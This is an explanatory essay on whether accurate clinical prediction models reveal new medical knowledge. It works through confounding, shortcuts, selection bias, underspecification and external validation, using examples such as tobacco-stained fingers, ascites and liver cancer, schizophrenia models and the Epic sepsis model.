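# Can a clinical prediction model be a source of new medical findings? What each test shows

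## What it means to predict an illness and to learn something new about it

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely it is that a particular person has a disease, or will later have an outcome such as a heart attack, from several facts about that person, such as age, family history, symptoms and blood pressure. Cardiologists have used such models for more than thirty years to decide who should get preventive treatment. Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, has made the models easier to produce and lets them use images, heart tracings and hospital records. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites counts of more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very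 few of them reach routine practice.

Some of the models predict well, and researchers who examine a good one occasionally find that it relies on a pattern no textbook describes. One example is the sign in the electrocardiogram (the tracing of the heart's electrical activity) that researchers linked in 2026 to sudden cardiac death. Such a pattern is a candidate finding, meaning that someone has taken it from a model and proposed it as new medical knowledge, but no one has yet tested it as such. Whether the model's accuracy shows that the pattern is true of the disease depends on what accuracy means here and how researchers measure it.

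### Training a model and scoring it

Researchers start with training data, the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. A program tries different settings for the model and keeps those that bring the model's estimates closest to the actual outcomes.

The usual score for a model's predictions is the AUC (area under the curve), which medical statisticians also call the c statistic. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. For example, a model might estimate risks of 80% and 40% for two patients who later fall ill, and 50%, 30% and 10% for three who stay well. That makes six pairs of an ill patient and a well one. The model ranks the ill patient higher in every pair except the one with risks of 40% and 50%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

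The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients by risk. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the AUC at 0.83, but a patient about to fall ill would then have an estimated risk of 8% instead of 80%. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well the estimated risks match the observed frequencies. According to Collins and colleagues, it is more likely than the AUC to deteriorate in new patients.

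A model scores too well when it is tested on the patients it was trained on, because it has fitted chance patterns in those patients along with general ones. This is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, they built models from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. With all the patients, the AUC was 0.815. When they built models on small samples and scored them on those same patients, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

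To test a prediction model, researchers set aside some patients and don't use their data until the test. These held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so the patients were treated at the same hospital by the same staff and measured on the same machines. A lockbox is a stricter version that nobody on the team opens until the model and the analysis are frozen, so the team can't keep checking results until they get one they like. External validation goes further and tests the unchanged model on patients from another hospital, region or country. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) links internal tests to reproducibility and overfitting, and external tests to whether the model works in other settings. Predictive validity is the general term for how well a model's predictions match what happens to patients it was not trained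 on.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a neural network to detect spreading breast cancer in image patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. The AUC averaged 0.98 on held-out slides from that hospital and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. Most of what the network had fitted therefore carries over to the second hospital, though a little of it was probably specific to the first hospital's laboratory.

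Suppose a hospital sent its suspicious slides to a separate laboratory that used a darker dye. Darkness would then predict cancer, and it would do so equally well in the held-out slides, since they went through the same two laboratories. Darkness would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome because of how the data arose, not because of the disease. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) note in *Beyond Perfect Scores* that it is often unclear whether a biomedical model relies on true clinical cues or on such spurious correlations. Testing the model at a second hospital with only one laboratory would expose the shortcut, but many models are never tested on outside data. Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, report a systematic review that found 363 models for predicting cardiovascular disease in the general population, of which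 only 36% had any external validation.

### Yellow fingers

A model can pass external validation by relying on a sign that does not cause the illness. The standard classroom example is the yellow-brown stains that heavy smokers often have on their fingers. Current smokers have about twenty times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Lung Cancer Prevention*, which puts the lifetime risk at 15% for men who smoke, 12% for women who smoke and 2% or less for people who do not. A model given only photographs of hands would therefore predict lung cancer far better than chance. It would do so in both Geneva and Osaka, because tobacco stains fingers everywhere.

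The stain does not affect the lungs. Smoking is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the pattern and the outcome and so makes them occur together. Unlike a dye that only one laboratory uses, smoking is also found among patients at other hospitals, so a model's success in new patients does not rule out confounding.

A Swiss hospital has actually studied the stains. John, Pasche and colleagues (2013), in *Tobacco-stained fingers*, matched 49 stained smokers with 49 unstained ones of the same sex and of similar age, height and total cigarettes smoked. Ten of the stained patients had a smoking-related cancer, so the odds were 10 to 39. Seven of the others did, odds of 7 to 42. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio, about 1.5, where 1 would mean no association. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that the data leave plausible, ran from 0.5 to 5.1. That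 is compatible with no link at all once smoking is equal, though 49 pairs are too few to exclude a sizeable one. (Of the 48 patients whose stains the researchers could describe, 23 had tried to get rid of them. Nobody supposes that it helped their lungs.)

*Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission* (John, Louis and colleagues, 2015) reports on 73 smokers with stained fingers and 70 without, followed for a median of 5.5 years. Of the patients with stained fingers, 43 died, against 26 of the others, a hazard ratio of 1.6 (the hazard ratio compares how fast deaths occur in two groups). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, amount smoked, cancer, diabetes and harmful drinking, the ratio was 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.4. The extra deaths were associated with smoking, cancer and alcohol. Stained fingers can still be a useful marker without being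 a cause, because a doctor who notices them on a ward round has found, at no cost, a patient who is likely to do badly and would benefit from help to stop smoking.

### Four claims about a pattern

When someone announces that a model has found something, the announcement may mean any of four things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before:

1. The pattern holds in new patients.
2. It adds to what medicine already knows.
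3. It comes from the disease, and not from care, equipment or record-keeping.
4. People can act on it to change the outcome.

External validation tests whether a model predicts an illness. To show that the model has also found something new, its pattern has to improve on what doctors already measure. Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026), writing for the American Heart Association in *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models*, ask whether a new marker improves prediction beyond the established risk scores, both in the original patients and in outside ones. Many factors that matter in a disease fail this test. In 58 cohorts that Petroaie and colleagues cite, adding body-mass index or waist size to the conventional risk factors did not meaningfully improve the prediction of cardiovascular disease. Obesity still affects the heart, but the other measurements already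 captured most of what it could add to the prediction.

The third claim is about where the predictive pattern comes from. A blood test taken at three in the morning may predict death, whatever its result, because a worried doctor ordered it. That pattern could hold in every hospital in the country and add predictive information to every existing score, but it would still reflect how doctors behave. Yellow fingers are harder to classify. They are not an artefact of hospital care, but they come from smoking rather than from the tumour.

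The fourth claim covers two kinds of action, and C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, shows the difference. It is a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or of its risk, whether or not it is a cause. Petroaie and colleagues report that each standard step up in measured C-reactive protein goes with a 1.33-fold risk of coronary heart disease. People whose genes raise the protein by the same amount have a ratio of 1.00, meaning no extra risk, so lowering the protein itself looks pointless. Measuring it can still help doctors choose who should take statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. The review calls this the triage route to action. In the target route, treatment works by changing the marker itself. Cholesterol in low-density lipoproteins can be used in both ways. The four claims therefore don't form a strict sequence, since a pattern can support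 action by triage without being a cause, and a real cause may have no treatment yet that alters it.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new or future observations. An explanatory modeller starts with a theory about what causes what and chooses a model to represent it. A predictive modeller needs only associations, may use the data to choose the model, and judges it by how well it predicts new cases.

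One might expect the true model to be the best predictor anyway. Shmueli shows that it need not be, using a standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the scatter in the outcome that no model can remove. Bias is how far the model's form departs, on average, from the true relationship. Var(f̂) is how much the fitted model would vary from sample to sample. In explanatory modeling, the main aim is to reduce bias, whereas in predictive modeling it is to reduce the sum of Var(Y), squared bias and Var(f̂). Suppose the correct model has no bias but many parameters to estimate, and a variance of 4, while a cruder model that leaves out some real causes has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Var(Y) is the same for both, so the cruder model predicts better, with a squared bias and variance that add up to 3 instead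 of 4, even though it is wrong about the disease.

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) separates prediction from counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would happen if the world had been different. Estimating who will get lung cancer is prediction, while estimating who would still get it after quitting smoking, or after scrubbing the tobacco stains off their fingers, is counterfactual prediction. Every decision to treat depends on the second kind of prediction.

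More data of the same kind will not turn a prediction of an illness into new knowledge about it. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two different states of the world would produce exactly the same data, no method can reliably tell which of them holds, however many records it has and however capable the AI behind it. For example, a register that lists tar stains and lung cancers but does not record smoking could contain the same data whether tar on the skin or inhaled smoke causes the cancer. Finding out which is the cause requires outside evidence, a new study design or an extra assumption.

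Prediction can still be useful to science. Shmueli argues that large new datasets contain relationships too complex to guess in advance, and that predictive models can uncover them and so suggest hypotheses. The philosopher Canca argues similarly in *Machine Learning as the Enemy of Science?* that a successful prediction is a new observation, and that the ordinary scientific method starts with the search for its explanation. I think the C-reactive protein case suggests that she goes too far when she adds that a physician who knows only that a patient will soon be back in hospital "can do nothing apart from acting like an oracle".

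A physician with that forecast can at least arrange an early follow-up visit, much as one with a C-reactive protein result can prescribe a statin. But the physician can't tell from the forecast alone why the patient is likely to return, or how to remove the cause.

### New in what sense

A pattern can hold up in new patients without adding to medical knowledge. Pizzochero and Ratti locate the novelty of a machine-learning model in the link it draws between inputs and outputs, and they count a link as more novel the less it depends on existing theory. A model has novelty by supply when it connects inputs and outputs that no medical theory connects. It has novelty by rivalry when a theory exists but the model reaches the outcome through different patterns. They add a weaker kind, novelty by improvement, where the model does what the theory does, only more reliably. Their own lymph node network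 may be an example of novelty by rivalry, because pathologists have criteria for recognising a metastasis, while the network works from pixels and may use features that no pathologist uses.

Supply is the strongest kind on their scale and also the easiest to claim wrongly. No theory of cancer includes the darkness of a laboratory's dye, so a model that relied on it would supply a link that medicine lacked. Pizzochero and Ratti acknowledge that a network fits a laboratory's practices along with the features of the disease. A link that fills a gap in medical theory therefore still has to meet the third claim before it counts as knowledge about an illness.

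To show that what a model has learned can be trusted, researchers usually rely on external validation, clinicians' judgment of whether the pattern makes sense, and agreement with known risk factors. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) uses the last of these. It trained models to predict 13 chronic diseases, compared each model's most influential features with the medical literature, and treats a match as strong evidence that the models deserve trust. Such a match is a rediscovery of risk factors already known to medicine.

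A model's rediscovery of known risk factors may well be a reason to trust its forecasts. It is a poor reason to believe a candidate finding, because a pattern that fills a gap in medical knowledge has no known risk factor to agree with, and one that contradicts accepted knowledge is likely to strike some clinicians as a mistake. External validation can test familiar and unfamiliar patterns alike, but it doesn't screen out patterns like yellow fingers, which predict lung cancer only because smoking causes both. What evidence would justify calling a pattern from a prediction model a new medical finding, and which of the four claims would it support?

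## Theory and simulation: why accurate prediction does not reveal causes

In real medical records, nobody knows for certain which factors cause an illness, so it is hard to tell whether a model has picked out the causes. In a simulated population, researchers set the causes themselves. They can then build a good prediction model, or derive one mathematically, and compare the factors it relies on with the true causes.

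### Fluid in the abdomen and cancer of the liver

Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, can make fluid collect in the abdomen (ascites) and also raises the risk of liver cancer. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which searches models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and blood tests for candidate findings, uses this to explain how ascites may appear to predict the cancer. Invented numbers show how strongly ascites can appear to predict it.

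Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cirrhosis. Half of them have ascites, as do 2% of the other 9,000. Liver cancer later develops in 10% of the patients with cirrhosis and 0.5% of the rest, and ascites does not change the risk in either group. The expected numbers are:

| Patients | Number | Liver cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis, ascites | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Cirrhosis, no ascites | 500 | 50 | 10% |
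| No cirrhosis, ascites | 180 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| No cirrhosis, no ascites | 8,820 | 44.1 | 0.5% |

Of the 680 patients with ascites, 50.9 develop liver cancer, a risk of 7.5%. Of the 9,320 without ascites, 94.1 do, a risk of 1.0%. The risk ratio, which is the first risk divided by the second, is about 7.4. Yet the ratio is 1 among patients with cirrhosis and 1 among patients without it. The overall ratio is 7.4 only because 74% of the patients with ascites have cirrhosis, compared with 5% of the patients without ascites.

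Statisticians have a notation for the difference between prediction and counterfactual prediction. *Everything Is Prediction* contrasts p(y|x), the chance of an outcome y among people who happen to have x, with p(y|do(x)), its chance if someone intervened to give everybody x. Here p(cancer|ascites) is 7.5%. To get the other quantity, average the two groups' risks according to their size in the whole population:

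p(cancer|do(ascites)) = 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.45%

Draining the fluid from every patient would give the same 1.45%, since ascites has no effect in either group. *Everything Is Prediction* adds that getting from one quantity to the other requires outside assumptions, however accurate the predictions are. Here, the outside assumption is that cirrhosis is the only link between ascites and cancer.

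As with the yellow fingers, testing the model on new patients would not reveal the problem. At a hospital where only 2% of patients have cirrhosis, ascites would still be associated with 6.2 times the risk of liver cancer.

Adjusting for cirrhosis exposes the confounding only if someone has recorded the cirrhosis. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for other features of the patients, 54 of the 68 associations between ascites and later diagnoses disappeared. But if doctors had diagnosed only half of the cirrhosis, and had missed the other half at random, the 9,500 patients with no recorded cirrhosis would include 430 with ascites, of whom 25.9 (6.0%) would develop cancer. Of the other 9,070, 69.1 (0.76%) would. The ratio of these risks is 7.9, which is higher than before the adjustment. In practice doctors would miss less cirrhosis in patients with ascites, so the ratio would be lower. But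 an association that remains after adjustment may still be entirely due to a confounder that the records capture badly.

### Effects of the illness, and people missing from the records

A sign can also predict an illness because the illness causes it. Suppose 1% of adults have an undiagnosed tumour that reduces their appetite, and 60% of them have lost weight, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 adults, 555 have lost weight, and 60 of these (10.8%) will be diagnosed with cancer within the year, as will 40 of the other 9,445 (0.4%). Weight loss comes months before the diagnosis, and people who have lost weight are more than 25 times as likely to be diagnosed, but helping them regain it would not shrink any tumours. This is reverse causation, and the dates in a medical record are poor protection against it because a disease begins before it is diagnosed.

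Reverse causation weakens a candidate finding less than confounding or a shortcut does. In this example, the disease causes the weight loss, so weight loss meets the third of the four claims. Doctors can act on it by sending the patient for a scan, but it fails as a target for treatment.

Selection into the data can create an association between two unrelated conditions. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 have a broken leg and 2,000 have pneumonia, independently, so that 20 have both. The hospital admits everyone with either condition and 5% of the remaining 97,020 people for other reasons. Among inpatients with a broken leg, 2% have pneumonia, the same rate as in the town. Among the other inpatients, 1,980 of 6,831 have it, or 29%. A model trained on the hospital's records would therefore predict a much lower risk of pneumonia for patients with a broken leg. That prediction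 is accurate for inpatients and would hold at any hospital with the same admission rules, but a broken leg does not protect people in the town from pneumonia.

Statisticians call admission a collider here, because the leg and the pneumonia both affect it. Selecting patients by admission creates a spurious association before anyone fits a model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that when data collection introduces selection bias, the model that predicts best on those data has to include the spurious association.

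### Significant and predictive

Medical researchers traditionally look for real associations by calculating a p-value, the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no association. They usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine* (2020) compares significance with prediction in 113,400 simulated datasets and four real ones.

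Each simulated dataset had 40 input variables and an outcome that was a weighted sum of some of them plus random noise. The researchers varied the number of patients from 50 to 100,000, the number of relevant variables from 1 to 40, the overlap between those variables, and the amount of noise. In some datasets they also made the relationships nonlinear, so that a straight-line model no longer fitted. On every dataset they ran an ordinary linear regression and recorded its smallest p-value. They also ran a LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful variables to exactly zero, and measured how well the selected variables predicted the outcome for simulated patients held out of the fitting. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for.

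When a model had even slight predictive power, at least one variable was nearly always significant. But significant variables did not ensure accurate prediction, since R² in datasets that had them ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%.

The real datasets, all standard teaching examples, were less tidy:

| Outcome | People | Significant variables | R² in new people, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
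| Birth weight | 189 | 3 of 8 | 0.08 |
| Prostate-specific antigen | 87 | 0 of 8 | 0.42 |
| Diabetes after one year | 442 | 1 of 10 | 0.46 |
| Lung capacity | 654 | 4 of 4 | 0.76 |

The birth weight data follow the simulated pattern, with three significant variables that together predict very little. In the prostate data, by contrast, eight variables predicted well but none was significant. The lung data matter most for medical discovery. Age, height, sex and smoking were all significant, but height alone gave an R² of 0.74. A researcher who kept only the variables needed for prediction would have kept height and dropped smoking, the only one of the four that a doctor could act on.

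The simulations support the view that a predictive pattern is usually a real association and not a fluke. They can't support more than that, because every simulated variable either helped to produce the outcome or had no effect on it. None caused both the outcome and another predictor, as cirrhosis does in the hypothetical liver patients. In those patients, ascites would be highly significant and would also predict cancer in new patients, even though it doesn't cause cancer.

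### Models that are biased on purpose

The LASSO deliberately drops variables. Shmueli's breakdown of prediction error showed that a model that leaves out real causes can predict better than the correct one, because fewer parameters have to be estimated. Machine-learning methods make use of this. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) defines the fallacy as using a model optimised for prediction as an explanation without considering what was given up to improve prediction.

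One problem is that a model's assumptions can be mistaken for results. The LASSO and similar methods assume that most variables have no effect, which tends to improve predictions even when it is false. They therefore produce a short list of important variables even when many variables matter. Del Giudice's clearest example is a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, who trained a program to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex, with 97% accuracy. They then took the brain regions with the most important weights as the main differences between the sexes. Their map showed a few scattered patches, as would be expected from a method that assumes few regions matter.

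Del Giudice doesn't claim that Luo and colleagues were wrong about the brain. Someone who commits the fallacy may still reach a true conclusion, and if only a few regions really differ, the method's bias will help to find them. Very large neural networks, with more adjustable settings than training examples, can avoid much of the bias, but they are so complicated that researchers need special tools to work out what they rely on.

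The same fallacy can lead researchers to deny a finding. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on one set of brain scans. All five distinguished men from women with 86–90% accuracy, and their scores for individual people agreed closely, but the most important regions differed between classifiers. In a 2021 preprint, the team took this as evidence that typical male and female brains do not exist. Del Giudice replies that accurate models could disagree in the same way even if the difference were perfectly stable, and the team partly revised its analysis before publication. So if two models of a disease rely on different features, that alone is not a reason to think either feature is a fluke.

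### Two blood markers and two stories

Two variables are enough to produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose that 1,000 patients have had two blood tests, A and B, each with a high or low result. Both results are high in 480 patients, both are low in 480, only A is high in 20, and only B is high in 20. The disease depends on A alone, and 20% of patients with a high A and 5% of those with a low A develop it.

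A model that uses only A has an expected AUC of 0.67, and a model that uses only B has one of 0.66, because B is nearly always the same as A. The two models give the same ranking for 960 of the 1,000 patients, but the first makes A look like the thing to lower and the second makes B look like it. Only the 40 patients whose tests disagree provide evidence to distinguish the models. On average, there will be 4 cases among the 20 patients with only A high and 1 among the 20 with only B high. The model that uses A will therefore usually score slightly higher, and the model that uses B will score higher in only about 4% of such samples. But a difference of about three patients is weak evidence for choosing a treatment.

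The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. As Del Giudice describes, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 that researchers report the range of importance a variable has across all models of a given type that predict about equally well, rather than its importance in a single best model. For both A and B, that range would run from nothing to nearly everything. This is the correct result to report, though it is less exciting than "the model relies on B".

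D'Amour and colleagues study the same problem in working systems and call it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

Their genetic example is a larger version of the one with two blood tests. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, so a score that predicts a trait from someone's genes usually includes one variant from each cluster as a stand-in for the rest. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. All did about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and was only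 weakly correlated with their performance on the British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

Their epidemic example shows that a model can fit perfectly and still leave a basic medical fact open. In the standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where β is the rate of transmission, D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious, and S/N is the share of the population still susceptible. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day. The early curves are identical. At the peak, however, about 3% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and about 40% in the second. Someone who wanted to know how long patients stay infectious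 would learn nothing from the quality of the fit, and would have to go and examine patients.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans. The versions differed only in their random starting points and in one component of the network, and they scored nearly the same. The researchers wanted to know how much the model relied on physiology, such as the value of a blood test, and how much on hospital routine, such as the hour someone ordered the test. They concluded that underspecification makes the answer ambiguous. Whether such a model's pattern meets the third claim may therefore depend on which of the 15 versions someone inspects.

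Retraining a model several times is an easy way to find this out, but it can't reveal the kind of error in the ascites example. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgment, so any well-trained model would use them. Fifteen retrained versions would all rely on the ink, and a model trained without any record of cirrhosis would rely on ascites every time it was retrained.

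More patients also help in only one of the two situations. With 100,000 patients, the blood tests in the example would disagree in 4,000, and about 400 cases against 100 would settle the question in favour of A. If nobody records cirrhosis, 100,000 patients only make the estimate of the misleading ratio of 7.4 more precise.

### Structure first, or search first

McCormick (2026) concludes in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that research should shift effort from more complex models to what he calls identifying structure. This consists of explicit assumptions about how the system works and how the measurements arise from it, and data collected so that rival explanations predict different results.

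Sosa and Betancourt's theorem rules out a reliable choice between two states of the world that would produce the same data. McCormick shows that a method that must choose anyway will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of those states. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well but disagree about whether draining ascites prevents cancer. The method has only the data to go on, so it gives each answer with the same probability whichever explanation is true. If it is right 70% of the time when one explanation is true, it can be right at most 30% of the time when the other is true.

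His historical example is miasma, the theory that bad air causes epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and the sanitary reforms the theory inspired often improved people's health, which seemed to confirm it. Recording more smells and more deaths could not have refuted the theory. Researchers refuted it by comparing households with different water supplies, and later by isolating the germs that caused the diseases.

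McCormick also runs a simulation based on Mendel's peas. When hybrid plants with round yellow peas breed with each other, the offspring are round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this ratio, but so does a rule under which every pea is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents. The two rules differ on a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled-green plant, where Mendel's rules predict equal numbers of all four types and the other rule still predicts 9:3:3:1. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the hybrid offspring alone and tested their predictions for this second cross. He then trained 60 more on data that included further crosses, each labelled by type. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores, the average disagreement between predictions for the second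 cross fell from 0.095 to 0.029, where 0 means full agreement.

The simulation is a fair illustration but a weak test, because the second set of networks had trained on the cross in question and would be expected to agree about it. It mainly shows that the right kind of data removes the disagreement. McCormick's practical demands are more useful to a researcher with a candidate finding. They are to state what the claim assumes, name at least one observation that would refute it, and list the other explanations that still fit.

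The best reply is that nobody can write down assumptions about a variable they have never thought of. Holland and colleagues argue that searches limited to predefined features can find only associations between things that already have names. Their own method splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns without a list of what to look for. Almost half of the scan patterns that predicted later illness were not consistently mentioned in the radiologists' reports. One of them, I87, is something around the liver and bile ducts that the team could not fully characterise. It was associated with 96 of the 141 later diagnoses they studied, and with 52 after adjustment for ten other patterns and for characteristics such as age and smoking. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign nobody has recognised before, in which case no researcher could have specified it in advance.

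McCormick grants much of this. He accepts that models can be valuable for generating hypotheses even when they are wrong about mechanisms, and he counts flexible models as an asset once there is identifying structure. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The reply seems right that the search can come first, and McCormick that announcing a finding should wait. Only a search without a preset list of candidates could have found I87. But a badly recorded confounder would also leave an association after adjustment, as happened with ascites when doctors had missed half of the cirrhosis. Radiologists will have to work out what I87 is a picture of before anyone can look for such a confounder or design a genetic study or a trial.

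## Testing the model on new patients and in other hospitals

Researchers can check whether a pattern such as I87 predicts illness in new patients without knowing what the pattern is, so this check, called validation, is usually the first test of a candidate finding. The new patients may come from the same hospital, from the same hospital a year later, or from another country, and this choice determines which mistakes the test can reveal.

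### What each test rules out

Held-out data protect against overfitting because the chance patterns in one group of patients rarely recur in another, but this protection weakens as the data are reused. Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated, worthless models on 100 held-out patients, half of them ill. Each model's AUC will differ from 0.5 by chance, typically by about 0.06, and the best of the 20 will reach about 0.61 on average. A team that picks that model and reports its score has in effect trained on the held-out patients. A lockbox prevents this because the team can use it only once, after choosing a model, and a worthless model will then score 0.5 on average.

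Patients in held-out data and in a lockbox usually fell ill in the same years as those in the training data. Validation at a later date might mean training a model on admissions up to 2023 and testing it on those from 2024. This exposes patterns that held only for a period, such as those due to a covid wave, a billing rule or a scanner that the hospital has since replaced. Running the model live, on patients as they arrive, also rules out leakage, the use of information that did not exist at the time of the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives discharge codes and notes written afterwards as examples.

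External validation detects a model's reliance on something specific to one place, such as a laboratory's dye, but not on a confounder that is present everywhere, such as smoking, or a habit of care that hospitals share.

### Schizophrenia models in other trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) put one kind of model through increasingly demanding tests, using data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs in 1,513 patients with schizophrenia. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled chronically ill adults, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The models used 217 variables from the start of treatment, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict who would be in remission four weeks later.

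The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy. To calculate it, they took the share of patients the model classified correctly among those in remission and among those not in remission, then averaged the two. As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Patients in the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
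| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is due to overfitting, and testing on any held-out data would have shown it. Only testing on the other trials could show the further fall to 0.54. Training on four trials at once did not help, and neither did using a more flexible kind of model.

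Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. Patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much between trials, the trials may have left out facts that matter (they recorded little about patients' social circumstances), or outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. Differences between patients can't fully explain the result, since the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials.

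Later results are better for remission, but not for percentage change in symptoms, the outcome that matters most to a researcher looking for new knowledge about treatment. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. In these tests, models predicting remission after three months reached a balanced accuracy of 63.5% and 65.7%, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Models predicting percentage change in symptoms barely worked, with a correlation between predicted and actual change of 0.20 in one direction and 0.14 in the other.

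One likely reason for the difference is that initial symptom severity was among the important features for predicting remission. A model can do fairly well by predicting that the most severely ill patients will still be ill in three months, but this gives little information about who responds to the drugs.

The number of variables may also matter. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), a model with 33 informative predictors generalized to new patients after training on only 384 people. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the model failed to generalize even after training on 1,414. Chekroud and colleagues gave their models 217 variables, so those models may have failed partly because of the method and not because of schizophrenia itself. Some loss of performance is still usual. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial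 functioning in psychosis*, a systematic review, found four studies with external validation, and performance fell in all four, with the smallest drop 2.3% and the largest from 78.9% to 59.3%.

A low AUC in a new hospital doesn't refute the pattern behind the model. Suppose a sign triples the risk of an illness, from 5% to 15%, in every hospital. Where half of the patients have the sign, it gives an AUC of 0.64 on its own. In a specialist clinic where 95% of the patients have it, the AUC is 0.52, because the clinic has hardly any patients without the sign to rank below the others. Researchers testing a candidate finding should therefore measure the pattern's own association with the outcome in the new patients, for example as an odds ratio, as well as the model's AUC.

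### A sepsis model and the orders of doctors

A model can also pass a test on new patients even if it contains no information that their doctors lack. The best-documented example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that repeatedly uses a patient's record to score their risk from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

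*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

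In a second study at Michigan, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's accuracy came after doctors had already acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the same model three times, each time cutting off its predictions at an earlier point:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged |
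|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a search for microbes in the blood) or a test of lactate, a substance that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Of the single cut-offs, the blood culture lowered the AUC the most, to 0.53. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection.

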